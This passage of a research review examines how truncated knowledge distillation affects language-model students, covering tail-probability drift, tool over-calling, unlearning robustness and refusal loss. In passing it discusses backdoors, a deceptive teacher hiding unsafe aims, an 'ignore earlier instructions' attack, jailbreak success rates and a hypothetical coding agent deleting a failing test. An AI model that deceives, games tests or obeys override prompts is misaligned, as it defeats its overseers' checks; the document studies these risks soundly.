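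Full-vocabulary training sometimes did worse than truncated training, even on average. Khanbayov and Kurban compared it with training on a head of 1,024 tokens for five pairs of models, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. With Gemma-3-4B as the teacher, the student scored 14.28 with the full target and 15.42 with the truncated one. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the truncated target did slightly better, at 18.34 against 18.62. The Gemma teacher typically had 1.2% of its probability outside the top 1,024 tokens and the Qwen teacher only 0.06%, which suggests that the value of the tail depends on how much probability the teacher puts there. Five pairs are too few to establish this, and it would not explain why the full target did worse for Qwen. Khanbayov and Kurban also acknowledge that a student that copies the teacher's tail more faithfully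 will copy any harmful behaviour in it more faithfully too.

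## Can the missing tail be put back?

A renormalised top-k loss lets the student's tail mass drift upwards, and in on-policy training it can rise enough to ruin the student. Huang and Wei document the clearest case in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* and propose a repair that adds almost no overhead. Other researchers have given the tail more weight in the loss, sampled it at random, or stored enough of the teacher's internal state to rebuild it. These repairs restore different amounts of the tail, and the one with the least overhead restores only its total mass.

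### How training inflates the tail

When both models are renormalised, reverse KL has zero gradient on every tail logit, but training can still raise the tail's probability by shrinking the head, because the softmax gives the tail whatever share the head loses. The gradients on the head logits sum to zero, so each step raises some of these logits and lowers others by the same total amount. But probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, so lowering a probable token's logit removes more weight than an equal rise in an improbable token's logit adds.

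Suppose the head has two tokens, which the student splits 90/10 and the teacher splits 50/50, and the student's tail mass is 5%. Training lowers the likelier token's logit and raises the other's in equal steps until the split is even. The likelier token's weight falls to a third and the other's triples, so 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.3. The head has lost 40% of its weight, which raises the student's tail mass to 8.1%, although no tail logit has moved. If the student starts at 50/50 and the teacher has 90/10, the same process cuts the tail mass to 3.1%.

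Huang and Wei derive the general condition. In the notation used here, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's tail mass by approximately

$$\Delta m_q \approx \eta\, m_q(1-m_q)\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\tilde q}\big(\tilde q(v), \log \tilde q(v)\big) - \mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\tilde q}\big(\tilde q(v), \log \tilde p(v)\big)\Big]$$

The tail mass rises if the covariance of the student's head probabilities with their own logarithms exceeds their covariance with the teacher's log-probabilities. Roughly, this means that the student's most probable tokens are the ones to which it gives too much probability compared with the teacher. The first covariance is never negative. The second is high when both models give high probability to the same head tokens, and it can be negative when they give it to different ones. In the 90/10 example the difference between the two starts at 0.158. A student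 far behind its teacher is likely to meet the condition at many positions. The derivation treats every logit as a separate parameter, which is untrue of a real network, and Huang and Wei offer it as motivation, not a guarantee.

On-policy training then adds a feedback loop, because the student generates its own training text, in these experiments at temperature 1 with no cutoff. At a tail mass of 1%, a response of the maximum length used here, 7,168 tokens, contains about 70 tokens from outside the teacher's head. Each one creates a prefix that the teacher would seldom have written. On such prefixes the teacher's predictions are less certain and its own tail mass grows, and earlier studies cited by Huang and Wei found that its guidance becomes unreliable. Poor guidance moves the student further from the teacher, so the student generates more tail tokens.

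The experiments trained three pairs of models on maths problems with a head of 16 tokens. OpenThinker3-7B taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B taught Llama-3.1-8B, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught Qwen3-1.7B. The student's tail mass and entropy rose steadily in all three. In the Qwen2.5 run, the student's tail mass reached about 0.6, and the teacher's reached about 0.5 on the same text. The student's entropy reached about 6 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 400 tokens at every position. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.2 as the tail mass grew from near zero to about 0.7.

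Tail mass and accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 across successive checkpoints of one run, but anything else that changed during training would also correlate with accuracy. The repair described below is better evidence because it changed how the tail was treated and prevented the collapse.

The measured damage also depended heavily on the sampling settings. The accuracies below 0.2 come from sampling at temperature 1. In the main benchmark results, which used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, the student trained this way still scored 68.8% on MATH-500. The lower temperature and the top-p cutoff probably removed much of the misplaced probability. Even with these settings, the same student scored only 23.1% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, while the repaired student scored 76.3%.

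The collapse doesn't always happen. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the tail mass rose in a 1.7-billion-parameter student but not in an 8-billion-parameter one. Letting the student choose the head also prevents the rise, but it made the student's responses grow to the maximum length within 50 steps, and the average maths score was slightly lower than with the teacher's head, at 29.8 against 30.2.

### One token that stands for the whole tail

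Huang and Wei's repair keeps the original probabilities of the head tokens and adds one imaginary token, whose probability is the tail mass. The loss is reverse KL over this slightly longer list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail token}} = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + m_q\log\frac{m_q}{m_p} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - m_q\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The loss leaves out only one of the three parts of the full reverse divergence, the mismatch within the tail. It needs nothing new from the teacher, because the teacher's tail mass is one minus the sum of the probabilities already kept. But the extra token is essential. When Huang and Wei dropped the renormalisation without adding the token, the student's tail mass passed 0.9 within 50 steps, and the student scored 3.35% on MATH-500.

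The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. For the "sampled token" column, the loss compares the two models only on the token the student generated.

| Student | Sampled token | Renormalised top 16 | Top 16 plus tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.23 | 33.42 | 38.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.62 | 10.60 | 18.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.27 | 42.22 | 44.62 |

Using the tail token improves scores by up to 8 points over renormalised training but by only 0.4 to 3 points over the sampled-token loss, so much of the larger gain comes from avoiding the harmful renormalised loss. The gain also depends on how far the student is behind the teacher. When the student was already close to a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, all the losses gave similar results. The tail token adds little training time, with a full run taking 23 hours and 2 minutes instead of 22 hours and 48 minutes.

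The tail token fixes the tail's total probability but not how it is divided among the tail tokens. Suppose both models have a tail mass of 0.01 and agree on the head. The teacher gives a harmful token a probability of 1 in a million, and the student gives it 1 in 1,000, at the expense of harmless tail tokens. The loss is exactly zero, although the harmful token is a thousand times too probable. The loss omits about 0.006 nats of divergence. Huang and Wei call the omitted part negligible in practice. That is fair for average accuracy, but an unsafe disposition can be entirely contained in the omitted part.

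The gradient shows why training can't single out such a token. For a tail token $v$ it is

$$q(v)\left(\log\frac{m_q}{m_p} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{tail token}}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the same for every tail token, harmful or harmless. When training shrinks an inflated tail, it mostly lowers the logits of the most common tail tokens and barely changes the logit of a token with a probability of 1 in a million.

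The repair limits the damage, because once the student's tail mass is down to 0.01, no tail token can have a probability above 0.01. A smaller head raises this limit because more of the teacher's probability falls in the tail. In a test with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a head of two tokens gave an average maths score of 30.43, almost as high as the 30.86 with 32 tokens, but that result is a poor guide to choosing the head size k if the concern is rare behaviour.

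Huang and Wei also describe a version that corrects for the omitted tail. Whenever the student writes a tail token, the loss adds a term comparing that token's share of the tail in the student and the teacher. On average, this loss and its gradient equal those of full reverse KL. The correction barely changed the benchmark scores, raising the maths average from 53.62 to 54.39 for one pair of models and from 44.62 to 44.65 for another. It acts on a harmful token only when the student writes it. Their training runs contain 86,400 responses, so a behaviour the student shows once in 10,000 responses would appear about nine times.

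Anshumann and colleagues had already tested the same idea off-policy with forward KL, calling it a "ghost token". With 50 tokens kept, it lowered the language-modelling loss from 2.80 to 2.77, closing 59% of the gap between no distillation and full distillation, and cut calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4%. The gradient on a tail token is $q(v)(1 - m_p/m_q)$, so the implied target for each tail token is the student's own probability multiplied by $m_p/m_q$, which rescales the student's tail to the teacher's total.

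### Giving the tail more weight

To correct individual tail tokens, the loss has to include the mismatch within the tail. Ordinary forward KL does include it, but multiplies it by the teacher's tail mass, which is usually small. Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don’t Ignore the Tail*, increase that weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail-aware}} = \text{gap in tail mass} + (1-m_p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q) + \frac{\beta}{\bar m_p}\, m_p\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

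Here $\bar m_p$ is the teacher's average tail mass over the current training text, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually set to 2. With $\beta = 2$ and an average of 10% of the probability in the tail, the mismatch within the tail counts 20 times as much as in ordinary KL. The gradients on the head logits stay the same, and the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher on every token.

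In the earlier example, a token had probability 1 in 1,000 in the student and 1 in a million in the teacher. With the weight of 20, that error adds about 0.02 nats to the loss, as much as the error on the 50/50 split between two ordinary words, which previously outweighed it. But the loss multiplies every tail token's contribution by the same factor, so the most common tail tokens still dominate. If the student gives a token a probability of 1 in a million and the teacher gives it 1 in a billion, the student's probability is again a thousand times too high, but the penalty is only about 0.00002 nats.

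Dasgupta and colleagues used three larger teachers to compare students trained with the new loss, using heads of ten tokens, against students trained on ordinary KL. The new loss raised average scores on eight language benchmarks from 49.1 to 50.3 with Phi-2 as the teacher, from 44.9 to 46.3 with Qwen2.5-3B, and from 45.8 to 47.0 with Gemma 2 9B. It also reduced calibration error, measured over the whole distribution rather than just the top token, by 6% to 8%. In separate validation tests, students trained with the new loss ended closer to their teachers in ordinary KL than students trained to minimise it. This suggests that students were learning the tail too slowly under the standard loss.

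For a 1.2-billion-parameter student, the method increases computation by about 1%, from 9.2 to 9.3 petaFLOPs per million training tokens. However, it needs the teacher's full distribution at every position, so it can't repair stored top-k probabilities, which lack information about individual tail tokens.

### Sampling the teacher's tokens at random

Anshumann and colleagues found a way to include the tail while storing less than a typical top-k file. At each position, they draw 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution, with repeats allowed, and use each token's share of the draws as its target probability. A token drawn 30 times gets a target of 0.6. The 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens on average.

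The method is unbiased because a token with probability $p(v)$ receives $p(v)$ of the draws on average. The forward-KL gradient on a logit is $q(v)$ minus the target, so the average gradient also equals the full-vocabulary one. Top-k is more accurate for any single position, since the k most probable tokens leave out the least probability. But it gives a tail token zero every time that position comes up, so its errors don't cancel as those from random sampling tend to.

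In a 300-million-parameter student, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was 4 degrees away from the full-vocabulary gradient, compared with 58 degrees for the 12 most likely tokens. Sampling also matched full distillation's language-modelling loss, which no top-k version had done. With a 3-billion-parameter student, sampling came within 0.01 of full distillation's loss, and both had a calibration error of 0.2%. Training from the stored samples ran 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as full distillation.

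Being right on average is less helpful for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears among the 50 draws only 0.5% of the time, and when it does, its target is at least 0.02, or 200 times its true probability. These errors average out if the student trains on many similar positions, but dangerous contexts may be scarce in the training text. Suppose the teacher gives a harmful token a probability of 1 in a million at each of 100 positions. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the 5,000 draws picks it, in which case the student gets a target of zero at all 100 positions, just as it would with top-k.

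In principle, developers could draw rare tokens more often and weight them less to compensate. Anshumann and colleagues tried sampling from distributions slightly flatter and sharper than the teacher's and found little difference. Drawing evenly from the whole vocabulary made the estimates so noisy that training diverged. They did not test schemes that target particular rare tokens.

Selecting tokens at random doesn't make a target unbiased unless they are also weighted correctly. To distil Gemma 3, Google draws 256 tokens at random and then renormalises. If it keeps the teacher's own probabilities for those tokens, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is selected about 2.5% of the time, and when selected, its target is near 1 in 10,000. Its average target is therefore about a fortieth of its true probability.

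### Storing the state behind the logits

A developer with access to the teacher's weights can keep the whole tail by storing the teacher's final internal state, as DeepSeek does, and recomputing the logits during training. Khanbayov and Kurban measured how much overhead this adds and how well the resulting students perform.

The table gives the storage needed per position with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The figure for random draws assumes 12 different tokens at three bytes each, the format Anshumann and colleagues used.

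| Stored for each position | Bytes | What it reveals about a single tail token |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 | Its probability |
| Final state, 16-bit numbers | 8,192 | Its probability |
| Final state, 8-bit numbers | 4,100 | Its probability, with a small error |
| Top 256 tokens | 1,536 | Only an upper limit |
| 50 random draws | About 36 | Usually zero, but correct on average |

Storing the states of Qwen3-4B for the 906 million positions in the NVIDIA experiments described earlier would take about 4.6 terabytes. That is roughly a sixtieth of the space for full logits but nearly 60 times the space for the 15-token heads. Rebuilding the logits also adds 0.6 to 2.1 billion arithmetic operations per token, depending on the teacher.

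The rebuilt distribution is accurate enough to be useful for rare tokens. Over 200 training steps, the loss from 16-bit states was identical to the loss from a teacher running alongside the student. With 8-bit states from Qwen3-1.7B, the largest error in any log-probability was 0.094, so the probability of a one-in-a-million token would be off by at most about 10%. The student needs to be trained on the rebuilt logits. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained students to reproduce the stored states directly, perplexity was between 685 and 244,352, too high to be useful for predicting text.

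Their five comparisons with the top 1,024 tokens used stored states as the full-vocabulary target. The table gives all five results, including the two that appeared earlier. Its tail column shows the probability the teacher typically assigns to tokens outside the top 1,024. A top-1,024 file takes 6,144 bytes per position.

| Teacher and student | Bytes for the state | Typical tail | Perplexity, stored state | Perplexity, top 1,024 |
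|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 1B | 5,120 | 1.21% | 14.28 | 15.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1B | 6,144 | 0.24% | 11.68 | 11.72 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 360M | 4,096 | 0.20% | 12.56 | 12.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6B | 4,096 | 0.06% | 18.62 | 18.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1.7B | 5,120 | 0.04% | 13.89 | 13.75 |

The stored state did better for the three teachers with the largest tails, though the margin was wide only for Gemma. Storage errors don't explain the two cases where it did worse, because Qwen students trained with the full teacher running alongside did no better than those trained from stored states.

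A complete target also doesn't ensure that the student learns the tail, as the slow progress of the full-vocabulary students in the drift experiment showed. Still, with stored states, a developer could later train from the same file using reverse KL or the tail-aware loss. Developers who can reach the teacher only through an interface can't use this method. It also saves no storage in on-policy training, where the teacher has to process new text from the student anyway.

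### When the teacher's tail is harmful

Exact supervision improves calibration but also passes on harmful content in the teacher's tail, as Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge. Copying the tail accurately is therefore only desirable if the teacher's rare behaviour is better than the student's. If the teacher gives a token that begins a dangerous command a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the student gives it 1 in a million, learning the teacher's distribution perfectly would make the student a hundred times more likely to write it. If the probabilities were swapped, the same training would make the student a hundred times less likely to write it.

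A single tail token doesn't pull the student towards the teacher in either case, since it carries no information about the dangerous token. This gives the student some protection from a bad teacher but also stops it from learning from a good one. The same trade-off could apply to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, if the teacher's logits contain traces of it. Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know whether the teacher or the student is safer in its rare behaviour, which benchmark scores and perplexity don't measure.

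## Does truncated distillation correct rare behaviour the student already has?

The student may quite often write tail tokens that the teacher almost never writes. Suppose a teacher gives the first token of a delete command a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the student gives it 1 in 10. Lowering that token's probability is probably the most important correction the student needs at that position. But the token is unlikely to be among the teacher's top 32, and a renormalised top-k loss has zero gradient on every token outside the top k. Truncation is therefore more likely to remove the correction for a bad token when the teacher gives that token a lower probability.

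### A student that calls tools too often

In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) followed one such token from the training loss to the student's finished responses. They trained the student, Qwen3.5-9B, on customer-service conversations in which it must either call a software tool, such as one that changes a booking, or reply in words. They used two teachers that started as copies of the same model, one fine-tuned only on tool calls and the other only on replies. A tag on each training example, which the student never saw, determined which teacher scored the student.

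The student wrote about 80% of the training responses itself, and the rest came from the dataset. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL to the midpoint between the two. It covered only the teacher's top 32 tokens, with both models' probabilities renormalised over those tokens. On responses from the dataset, a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.3 helped preserve the format of the calls.

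After training, the student made 91.5% of the required calls, up from 68.5%. But it also called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have replied, up from 7.2%. Shen and colleagues call this error *over-calling*.

Qwen's format opens every tool call with a single special token, so it was possible to check whether the training signal reached that token. On 500 prompts that needed a reply, the response teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token only 0.4% of the time. The teacher gave the tool-call token an average probability of about 6 in 100 million, while the trained students gave it about 16%, more than two million times as much.

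The table shows how the choice of head changes the correction. A negative number in the last column means the loss lowers the token's logit.

| Head on reply prompts | Prompts where it includes the tool-call token | Push on the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 0.4% | −0.000002 |
| Teacher's top 128 | 22.6% | −0.009 |
| Teacher's top 256 | 52.2% | −0.022 |
| Top 32 of teacher and student combined | 100% | −0.041 |
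| Full vocabulary | 100% | −0.041 |

On prompts that needed a tool call, the tool teacher ranked the same token first every time, so the token was in that teacher's head and the loss raised its probability. Truncation reduced this upward push to about a seventeenth of its full-vocabulary strength, but it removed almost all of the other teacher's downward push. The student was therefore trained directly on when to call a tool, but it received almost no direct training on when not to call one.

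Opening a call by mistake also affects the tokens that follow. When Shen and colleagues forced the student to open a call on reply prompts, its per-token divergence from the response teacher was 2.7 times as high as when they forced it to reply in words. The teacher scores these later tokens, but only after the student has started the call.

### What happens when the token goes back in

The researchers then repeated the training with the tool-call token added to the response teacher's head at its exact teacher probability. They first added it only at the start of each response. Calls at the start fell from 13.4% of reply cases to 3.1%, but calls after some ordinary text rose from 0.8% to 10.4%. Total over-calling barely changed because the student had learned to write a few words before calling the tool.

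Adding the token at every position closed that route and cut over-calling to 3.7%. However, recall of required calls also fell by 12.4 points, and complete success on a test of longer conversations fell from 7.0% to 3.4%. The same parameters produce both necessary and unnecessary calls, so reducing the unnecessary ones also reduced the necessary ones.

| Training signal | Over-calling | Required calls made |
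|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Plus tool-call token at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Plus tool-call token at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Plus an unrelated token at every position | 13.3% | 90.4% |
| Plus an unrelated token with the same logit gradient | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| Top 32 of teacher and student combined | 7.4% | 87.0% |

The two unrelated-token controls test whether any extra token would have worked. The first added the tail token whose teacher probability was closest to the tool-call token's, and it had almost no effect on over-calling. The second kept the loss value and gradient that the tool-call token would have produced but applied that gradient to the unrelated token's logit. This helped only slightly and badly damaged performance on another tool-use test. The second control is also an imperfect match for adding the tool-call token, because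 a gradient on a different token reaches the rest of the network through different weights.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the missing token contributed to over-calling. They don't show how much of the over-calling was due to truncation, since Shen and colleagues did not train a student on the full vocabulary. Such a student might also have over-called, because the tool teacher would have given it a much stronger upward push.

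Combining the teacher's and the student's top 32 tokens looks like the most practical repair. It brought over-calling almost back to its starting level while keeping most of the gain in required calls, and it didn't require knowing in advance which token mattered. The combined head averaged about 39 tokens and made each training step 16% slower. It also had a side effect in longer conversations, where the student made a call on 81% of the turns that needed one, down from 93% with the teacher's head.

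Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-8B, which writes tool calls as structured text beginning with a brace and a quotation mark. The response teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.98% of its probability but never included this opening token on 500 reply prompts. Neither did its top 256, and the token's median rank was about 106,000. The combined head included the token for 98% of prompt–student pairs and nearly matched the full-vocabulary push.

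The Llama student initially over-called in 59.7% of reply cases. Training with the teacher's top 32 tokens cut this to 28.8%, and training with the combined head cut it to 11.1%. Truncated distillation therefore roughly halved over-calling, even though the token that starts a call was missing from the response teacher's head. This may be because updates to other tokens change shared parameters, or because the cross-entropy loss on dataset responses also lowers the probability of tail tokens. The study doesn't separate these effects, but it does show that a behaviour can change even when the direct gradient is zero. The same recipe doubled over-calling in Qwen, which began with far less of it.

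### From unnecessary calls to unsafe acts

The mechanism isn't specific to tools. If a student is more likely than its teacher to begin a dangerous command, the teacher's head can easily omit the token whose probability needs lowering. But the size of the effect may differ for unsafe behaviour. Over-calling happened in about one in seven reply cases, and one of the teachers was directly reinforcing the token that opens a call. A developer wouldn't normally include a teacher that reinforces an unsafe act. Unnecessary calls are also not unsafe in themselves, and a dangerous answer may have no single token that distinguishes it from a safe one.

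For a rarer token, putting it back would do much less. With $m$ as the midpoint between the teacher's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$, the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence on token $j$'s logit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q(j)\left(\log\frac{q(j)}{m(j)} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)\right)$$

If the teacher almost never writes the token and the two models otherwise agree, the push is about 0.35 times the student's probability when that probability is small. A token to which the student gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a push of about 0.000035, less than a thousandth of what the tool-call token got from the full vocabulary. The combined head might not help either, because a token that rare may fall outside the student's own top 32.

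Truncated distillation is more likely to correct a rare response made up of fairly common steps. For example, the coding agent deletes a failing test through four choices, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and the combined head would include all four. If the teacher almost never takes the first step, the push on that step is about 0.03, close to the push on the tool-call token. Halving the probability of that step would halve the rate of deletions. The student also reaches the first choice in every response, so on-policy training can correct it without waiting for a complete deletion.

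On-policy training gives a student few chances to learn a behaviour that depends entirely on a situation the student seldom creates. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found that the less often a student gave a new response at first, the more supervision it needed before it began to learn that response.

### What remains in the weights

Even if training corrects the student's outputs, the old behaviour may be easy to bring back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this for *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose a capability it already has. For example, a developer might want to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon without damaging the rest of the model.

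The researchers began with an ideal teacher, a 100-million-parameter model trained only on English. They also trained a model of the same design on both English and Korean. The English-only model then taught two students. One was the bilingual model, with all its weights intact, and the other started from random weights. Both students came to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps to see how quickly it learned the language.

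The student with intact weights recovered its Korean rapidly, while the one with random weights learned about as slowly as the teacher. A second experiment gave the same result with a teacher that could add and subtract but had never been trained on multiplication or division. Before the fine-tuning, the two students behaved alike. A low disposition to use a capability is therefore weak evidence that the student has lost it, because the student may need very little training to recover it.

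Nobody has such a teacher for a large model, since making one requires removing every relevant document before pre-training. So Lee and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each result into a fresh student. All three students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher whose unlearning had gone badly. It kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3%.

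Training from random weights costs far more than ordinary unlearning, which led the researchers to try partly damaged students as well. They mixed the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the scale of the noise. They then distilled the undamaged teacher into this student until it recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it had used one pass of the pre-training data. More damage made the lost capability harder to relearn but required more training to restore performance on the wanted tasks. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

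| Student's starting weights | How fast it relearns the removed capability |
|---|---|
| Intact | Quickly, even after matching an ideal teacher |
| Partly damaged | More slowly as the damage increases |
| Random | About as slowly as an ideal teacher |

At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation. Results were less clear-cut on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, which Lee and colleagues tested on a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks. Damage and distillation made the knowledge harder to restore, but the student scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since the distillation data amounted to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

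In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues that unlearning usually disconnects a capability from the prompts that evoke it but leaves the underlying structure in place, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage, but that damage never guarantees it, so developers still have to test whether the capability returns.

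Lee also speculates that a fresh student could turn out better than a deceptive teacher that behaves safely while hiding unsafe aims, because the student would learn from the teacher's safe outputs without building the hidden structure. This is plausible if the outputs are safe everywhere the student trains, but no experiment here tests it. The student must also not share the teacher's initial weights, since sharing them can help hidden traits transfer. Most students in this field start as trained models, so they are closer to the bilingual student than to a fresh one. Google's Gemma models are closer to the fresh student because they learn from a teacher during pre-training.

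### Can a student with intact weights become robustly safer?

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such students without damaging them. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages as safer text or refusals before pre-training. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart trained on ordinary data. In the on-policy version, the student responded to prompts from the safety data, and the loss was reverse KL over the student's top tokens, with both models' probabilities renormalised over those tokens. A cross-entropy loss on ordinary instructions and safety examples helped preserve the student's general ability.

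The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks. The first row shows the safety-pretrained model, which had also received ordinary safety training.

| Model | Before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% |
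| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Off-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| On-policy student of an ordinarily trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

Before the maths training, the on-policy and off-policy students of the safety-pretrained teacher looked almost equally safe, but afterwards the off-policy student failed three times as often. Shang and colleagues found a likely reason. Where the original student had continued a harmful prompt with harmful words, on-policy training lowered the probability of those words much more than off-policy training did. This fits the tool-call results, because a head that the student chooses includes the tokens it is most likely to write. However, the off-policy version also used forward instead of reverse KL, so the source of the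 training text may not explain the whole difference.

The protection was limited. When 10% of the later fine-tuning data was unsafe answers, the on-policy student failed 51.0% of the time on a different set of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. This advantage disappeared at 20% and above, but the safety-pretrained model failed only 23.2% of the time at 20%. The student had picked up some of its teacher's resistance to losing safety during harmless fine-tuning, but much less of its resistance to fine-tuning on unsafe answers, as Lee's account of intact weights would predict.

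The same caution applies to their unlearning result. They trained Zephyr-7B, which had seen hazardous biology, using a teacher that never had. After maths training, the student's accuracy on a hazardous-biology test rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the accuracy of a model given ordinary unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But maths training puts little pressure on a model to recover biology. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their students on the removed material itself, which is a much harder test.

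*DUET* (2026) used an easier attack. Its teacher was a model with a prefix telling it not to answer certain questions, and distillation trained that behaviour into the student's weights. On questions about Harry Potter, a prompt telling the prefixed model to ignore earlier instructions raised its score from 4.5 to 37.6, almost back to normal. The distilled model resisted this attack better. That resistance is useful against users who can only write prompts, but this result doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

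### Safety that never reached the student

Distillation can also leave a student without good behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. A student with a low refusal rate after distillation either never learned to refuse, or could refuse before distillation and lost the habit. To find out which, we have to test the exact model the student started from.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the students of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. On a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 80% for the ordinary models and 20% for the students. This gap alone does not show that distillation destroyed most of the students' safety training.

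But at least two of these students had no documented safety training to lose. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from the teacher, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. They are related to the instruction-following models in the comparison but were not trained from them. For these two, the gap mostly reflects safety behaviour that the students never acquired.

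Some refusal did transfer to the Llama student, but whether it refused depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning. In a larger OpenAI model, the outcome emerged more gradually. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* suggests that the student may have copied the form of its teacher's deliberation without its full function. If so, a small change in the sampled opening could turn a refusal into an answer.

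Other traits moved in different directions, so a single "safety loss" figure leaves out much of the variation. Kini and colleagues found that the students leaked private information less often than the ordinary models (49.7% against 96.5% when the prompt included examples of leaking). But the students refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models, and gave stereotyped responses about twice as often.

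Adding safe responses from the teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1, and attacks on them still often succeeded. The reasoning before these safe answers often didn't identify the danger, or went back and forth on whether to comply. Removing every sample with a risky pattern would have left 6.6% of the data.

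*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on a safe teacher's refusals became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, the success rate of such attacks fell by 6.67 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.71 for Qwen3-8B, but still rose by 6.98 for Gemma-2-2B. They attribute the loss of safety largely to the choice of training data. Text-only training copies whatever the selected responses contain, including anything a refusal says beyond declining the request.

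### Safety that wore away

Other students started with safety training and lost some of it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled reasoning model was less safe than the safety-trained model it came from. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of loss after distillation on harmless instructions, and the format of the training prompts made it worse. That study used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller when developers update all the model's weights.

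These losses could happen without truncation. Whether a model refuses depends on the prompt, so if the training prompts contain no dangerous requests, nothing directly trains the student to keep refusing them. Meanwhile, every update still changes parameters that refusal relies on.

The loss isn't universal either. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. After distillation, the models refused some risky questions less often, particularly those about discrimination, but most also gave fewer harmful responses. In one set of tests, the highest rate of harmful responses fell from 17.77% to 7.61%. A model that stops refusing may still answer safely, so researchers need to measure refusals and harmful responses separately.

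Weakened safety behaviour may take little data to restore. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on harmless reasoning made a safety-trained model less safe, but adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning lowered the attack success rate again. This resembles the fast relearning in Lee and colleagues' intact students, except that here the surviving structure is useful. The comparison is only suggestive, because 50 examples might also be enough to teach a model that had never learned to refuse. The repair was also incomplete, because in about 37% of the safe responses the model still reasoned towards complying before it gave a safe answer.

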